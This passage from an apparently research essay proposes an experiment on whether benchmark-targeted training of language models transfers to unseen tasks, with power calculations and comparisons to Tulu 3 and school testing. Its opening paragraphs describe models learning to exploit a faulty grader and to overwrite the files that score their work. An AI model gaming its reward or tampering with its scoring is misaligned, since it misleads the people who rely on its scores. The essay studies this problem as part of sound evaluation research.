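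Whether a model can learn to trigger a scoring error matters more than how common the error is. Random grading mistakes mostly slow learning. But when researchers made an arithmetic grader accept any response containing the word "python", the model learned to exploit it, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. Milder cases are harder to spot. In one coding study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

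Cheating on a benchmark usually makes transfer look worse than it is. Suppose training raises a model's benchmark score by 20 points and its score on a new task family by 6, a transfer ratio of 0.3. If 8 of the 20 points came from an exploit, the model's real ability on the benchmark rose by only 12 points, and the ratio for real gains is 0.5. Either way, a customer who expected the 20-point gain to carry over gets only 6 points on the new tasks.

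An exploit can also hide a gap if it works on the outside test too. A model that has learned to overwrite the files that score its work may do the same on any outside test that allows it, which would raise its scores on both the benchmark and the outside test. Scoring the outside tasks differently, such as by human review of the finished work, makes this less likely. Reading a sample of the model's attempts on both tests would show whether it solved the problems or exploited the scoring.

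## An experiment that would answer the question

A single experiment could combine a broadly trained comparison model, several levels of benchmark targeting, and unpublished tests of other tasks. Most experiments so far lack at least one of these. The BETR study comes closest. It matched pretraining data to one, ten or 39 benchmarks and tested the models on those benchmarks and on others. But it measured the variation between repeated runs on only one of its datasets, and its tests were public. The design below applies to the later stages of training, where targeting a benchmark takes the least compute.

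### One base model, four kinds of training

Olmo 3 is a good base model for this experiment because its training data is public, so researchers can check whether the data includes the target benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues gave this reason for releasing a set of models called RL-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, with separate runs for maths, code, instruction following and a mixture. They also removed practice problems that overlapped with the base model's earlier training data. This design is close to what the experiment needs, but each run trained on a subject instead of a benchmark.

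DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated school maths questions in 56 categories, would be a better target than MATH, because Olmo 3 has already trained on variants of MATH's practice problems. Ettinger and colleagues kept DeepMind Mathematics out of their development decisions, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base models score only 23.7 and 29.6 on it. The experiment would have four arms, each a group of runs that get the same treatment.

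| Arm | Training material |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Practice questions for DeepMind Mathematics |
| Suite | Practice questions for DeepMind Mathematics and nine other benchmarks |
| Wide | Several hundred kinds of task, with no school maths |
| General text | Ordinary documents like those in pretraining |

The first three arms would use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, answer checker and rule for adjusting difficulty. General text has no answers to check, so the general-text arm would train on predicting the next token. This arm would show what extra training does by itself, but any difference from the other arms could come from the training method.

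The main comparison is between the benchmark arm, which is targeted and narrow, and the wide arm, which is neither. The suite arm helps separate the effects of targeting and narrowness because it is targeted but more varied than the benchmark arm. A laboratory that has the resources for a fifth arm should add the target's practice questions to the wide mixture.

Each run would save a copy of the model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. If the learning rate stays constant, each copy is equivalent to a finished run of that length, so all five levels of pressure take no more training compute than the longest run alone. With two model sizes and five random seeds (the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the data), the experiment needs 40 runs and produces 200 models.

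The larger model size accounts for most of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 GPUs. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, 20 such runs would cost about $4.5 million, more than the $2.75 million they estimate for training the original model. Cutting each run to five days would lower the total to about $1.1 million. A smaller laboratory could run all the seeds at 7 billion parameters and only one or two at 32 billion.

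### Tasks that nobody has seen

A separate team would write the held-out tasks after the cutoff date of all the training data, without knowing what each arm's data contains. The team would release no scores until training had finished, so that nobody could adjust a run in response to them.

The experiment could use forty task families, with ten at each of four distances from the target. The closest group would be other kinds of mathematics, such as finding the error in a proof. The second would be subjects that involve calculation, such as accounting, and the third would be puzzles and exams with short answers but no maths. The most distant group would be open-ended work that people grade, such as editing a report. A further set of new and reworded questions from the target would show how much of the benchmark gain is memorisation.

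The distance between training and test tasks also depends on the arm of the experiment. A broad training mixture may include near-copies of the tests, which is the concern about Zeng and colleagues' held-out environments. The researchers should therefore leave whole groups of tasks out of the broad mixture and report the closest training task to each test in every arm.

The experimenters also need to check that the families of tests measure different things. Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 70 released models. The experimenters could use the same method to find apparently different families that measure nearly the same thing. Trying the families on unrelated models would also show which are too easy, too hard or too erratic. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less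 common one.

Finally, someone should try to cheat on any benchmark the experiment uses. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, an essay by shash42, recommends optimising for a new benchmark before releasing it, because this often reveals shortcuts that its designers missed. In one such test, at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, could be answered without the images. The essay also suggests asking what a model trained to score 90% would still be unable to do, which is a good way to choose held-out families.

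### Comparing the arms twice

The experiment should compare the arms at equal compute and again at equal benchmark scores. The two comparisons can favour different arms, as in the following invented example.

| Steps | Benchmark arm: target | Benchmark arm: new tasks | Wide arm: target | Wide arm: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 42 | 54 | 41.5 |
| 200 | 66 | 44 | 57 | 43 |
| 400 | 72 | 46 | 60 | 44.5 |
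| 800 | 78 | 48 | 63 | 46 |
| 1,600 | 84 | 50 | 66 | 47.5 |

When both arms train for 1,600 steps, the benchmark arm scores 50 on new tasks and the wide arm scores 47.5. But when both arms score 66 on the target, the wide arm scores 47.5 on new tasks and the benchmark arm scores 44. With these results, a developer with a fixed budget would do better with benchmark training, while a customer choosing between two models that both score 66 would do better with the broadly trained one.

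The experiment needs both comparisons. At equal target scores, the wide arm has had eight times as much training, so its lead might come from the extra training rather than the variety. At equal compute, the benchmark arm has a much higher target score, so we can't tell whether that score exaggerates its wider ability. Matching on scores also favors models that scored well by luck, so the researchers should use half of the target's questions to match the models and the other half to report their scores.

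The main quantity to estimate is the slope b in

held-out score = a + b × log₂(steps)

The slope b is the number of points a model gains on new tasks each time its training doubles. In the example, b is 2.0 for the benchmark arm and 1.5 for the wide arm, a difference of 0.5 in favour of the benchmark arm. Plotting new-task scores against benchmark scores gives a different slope, the number of points gained on new tasks for each point gained on the benchmark. This slope is 0.33 for the benchmark arm and 0.5 for the wide arm.

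A straight line would miss a rise followed by a fall. Scores of 40, 43, 45, 43 and 40 have a slope of zero, just as constant scores do. With five levels, researchers can also fit a curve and look for a peak. They should repeat the analysis in log-odds, in case floor or ceiling effects distort the slopes.

### How many items, seeds and families

Suppose two models each get about half of the held-out items right. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If each model answers its own set of items, each set needs

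(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 items

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.25 when the model is right half the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each one. If one set of items happens to be hard, it is hard for both models, and much of that luck cancels out. When the two models' scores are equally variable, pairing multiplies the number of items by one minus the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the requirement to 4,900. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of only a third, but its own figures imply a half.)

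Repeated attempts at each item also help, because a model may solve an item once and fail it the next time. The table assumes that each model's chances of success are spread evenly across items from 0% to 100%, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.8 across items.

| Items | Attempts per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each model | 1 | 9,800 |
| Same for both | 1 | 7,200 |
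| Same for both | 4 | 2,300 |
| Same for both | 10 | 1,300 |

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, can do the paired analysis.

These figures account only for random variation in items and answers. Training the same model again with a different seed also changes its score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports three fine-tuning runs that trained a model to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in their seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 76 runs per arm, however many items the test had.

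That is probably too pessimistic for most experiments. One bad run caused nearly all the variation, and three runs are too few for a good estimate. In the BETR study, the standard deviation across ten pretraining runs was only 0.24. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs per arm would be enough. The laboratory should therefore start by repeating one arm several times to estimate the standard deviation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead, which takes less compute but would miss failures in which a whole run ends up low.

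The choice of task families is a third source of luck. Suppose the wide arm's lead averages 2 points but varies between families with a standard deviation of 4. Detecting that average would take 32 families, even with unlimited items in each, because adding items only makes the estimate for each family more precise. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

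All three sources add up. The variance of the difference between two arms is roughly

2s²/S + f²/F + v/N

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds and S is the number of seeds per arm. In the second term, f is the standard deviation of the difference across families and F is the number of families. In the third, v is the variance of the paired difference on one item and N is the total number of items. Adding items shrinks only the third term.

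With s at 1 point, f at 4 points and ten attempts per item, an experiment with five seeds and 40 families of 50 items could detect a difference of about 3 points. Doubling the items to 4,000 would lower the detectable difference only to 2.8 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 12 seeds, 100 families and 4,000 items. The first design has only ten families at each distance, so at a single distance it could detect only differences of about 5 points or more. It would therefore show how transfer falls with distance only if the fall was steep.

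### A final phase of practice

To separate a lack of ability from a lack of preparation, every arm would get the same brief training on each family, as in Train-before-Test, and then answer new items from that family. Suppose the wide arm leads by 48 to 44 before this training. If both arms score 55 afterwards, the benchmark arm was unprepared. If the wide arm still leads, by 56 to 52, the benchmark arm probably lacks some ability that brief training can't supply.

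The researchers should train a fresh copy of the model on each family, so that practice on one doesn't help with another. Doing this for only the last checkpoint of each run would take 1,600 short training runs. They should test each copy after perhaps 50 and 200 examples, because with longer training the model could learn the ability it lacked, which would hide the difference.

### Deciding in advance what would count

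The researchers should publish their predictions before training starts, because with four arms and 40 families, someone could later find results to support almost any view.

| Result | Position it supports |
|---|---|
| The benchmark and wide arms match on new tasks, at equal compute and at equal target scores | A common ability drives scores, and targeting does little harm |
| Both arms improve on new tasks, but the benchmark arm improves more slowly | Targeted training transfers less |
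| The benchmark arm falls below the base model, but the general-text arm doesn't | Targeting damages other abilities |
| The benchmark arm wins at equal compute but loses at equal scores | Targeting is efficient, but its scores exaggerate wider ability |
| The suite arm matches the wide arm, and both beat the benchmark arm | Narrowness does the harm, not targeting |
| The wide arm's lead disappears after brief practice | The arms differ in readiness more than in ability |

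A small experiment will often miss a real difference, so failing to find one isn't evidence that the arms are equal. To support the first position, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference should lie within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 3 points either side of zero.

### Tests that developers set aside

A developer that is already training models can get part of the answer with little extra work by splitting its benchmarks into two groups. It checks its scores on the development group throughout and runs the unseen group only at the end. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for turning Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, paired a development benchmark with an unseen one for each skill. For example, it paired MATH with DeepMind Mathematics as the unseen benchmark.

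The team also retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without certain parts of its supervised fine-tuning data. Subtracting those scores from the full model's shows what each part contributed. One part was "persona" data, which a language model generated from descriptions of imaginary people. The last two rows of the table show the effect of the later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning.

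| What the team added | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Maths data | MATH +8.0 | DeepMind Mathematics +9.0 |
| Persona data | IFEval +19.2 | IFEval-OOD −0.4 |
| Later stages | MATH +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics +3.1 |
| Later stages | IFEval +9.6 | IFEval-OOD +6.7 |

The maths data helped equally on MATH and DeepMind Mathematics, but only a quarter of the later gain on MATH carried over to DeepMind Mathematics. *Tulu 3* attributes this mainly to formatting. MATH often requires mathematical typesetting code, and the trained models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, which disrupted their reasoning and interfered with the answer checker. A brief final practice phase would show whether formatting explains the whole gap.

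The persona result is more striking. The persona data raised the score by 19 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows 25 kinds of precise instruction, such as limits on length. It did not raise the score on IFEval-OOD, which the team built in the same style with 52 new kinds of instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. IFEval-OOD is harder, which could hide a small gain but probably not one near 19 points.

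The Allen Institute for AI has kept up the practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on its development tests largely carried over to the unseen ones. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose each of the four held-out benchmarks to match a broad ability they were already targeting, so the split tests transfer to fairly similar tasks. There is also no broadly trained model for comparison unless the team retrains Olmo 3 on different data, as in the table.

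### Sealed twins and release dates

A team building a new benchmark could write twice as many questions as it needs, publish a random half and keep the rest private. GSM1k came years after GSM8K, so its questions had to be written to match the original difficulty. A random split makes the two halves equally hard on average, so if a gap later opened between a model's scores on them, it would be good evidence of fitting to the public half. However, testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer, so each test makes the private half less secure. The comparison also measures only the nearest kind of transfer, to new questions of the same type.

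A benchmark's release date provides another natural experiment, because developers can't have targeted the benchmark with models that finished training before then. Researchers could run models trained before and after the release on the benchmark and on similar but obscure tests. If scores on the benchmark jump after its release while scores on the obscure tests continue their earlier trend, targeting is a likely cause. A jump on one benchmark would be weak evidence, because developers start targeting it at different times and also improve their models for other reasons. The same pattern across 20 benchmarks would be strong evidence.

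School testing offers a precedent. In 1996–97, Chicago began to attach serious consequences to a standardised test. Pupils in three grades could be held back for low scores, and teachers at the weakest schools could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002; journal version 2005) compared the results with Chicago's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Maths and reading scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but scores on a low-stakes state test showed no comparable jump.

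In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that in Kentucky, too, scores rose more on a high-stakes state test than on lower-stakes tests. Teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

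The parallel with AI is imperfect. Jacob attributes part of the Chicago gains to pupils trying harder on the test, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The two tests in each study also covered somewhat different material. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that even real learning won't fully carry over between tests with different purposes, so comparing their trends is useful only when the trends differ by a very large amount. They recommend identifying which specific skills improved.

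Jacob broke down pupils' gains on Chicago's maths test by skill. Pupils improved most on computation and number concepts, which the test emphasised, and little if at all on estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. Researchers could do the same for a language model by sorting a benchmark's questions by skill before looking at the scores. They would need only the model's answers from before and after training, which many laboratories already keep.
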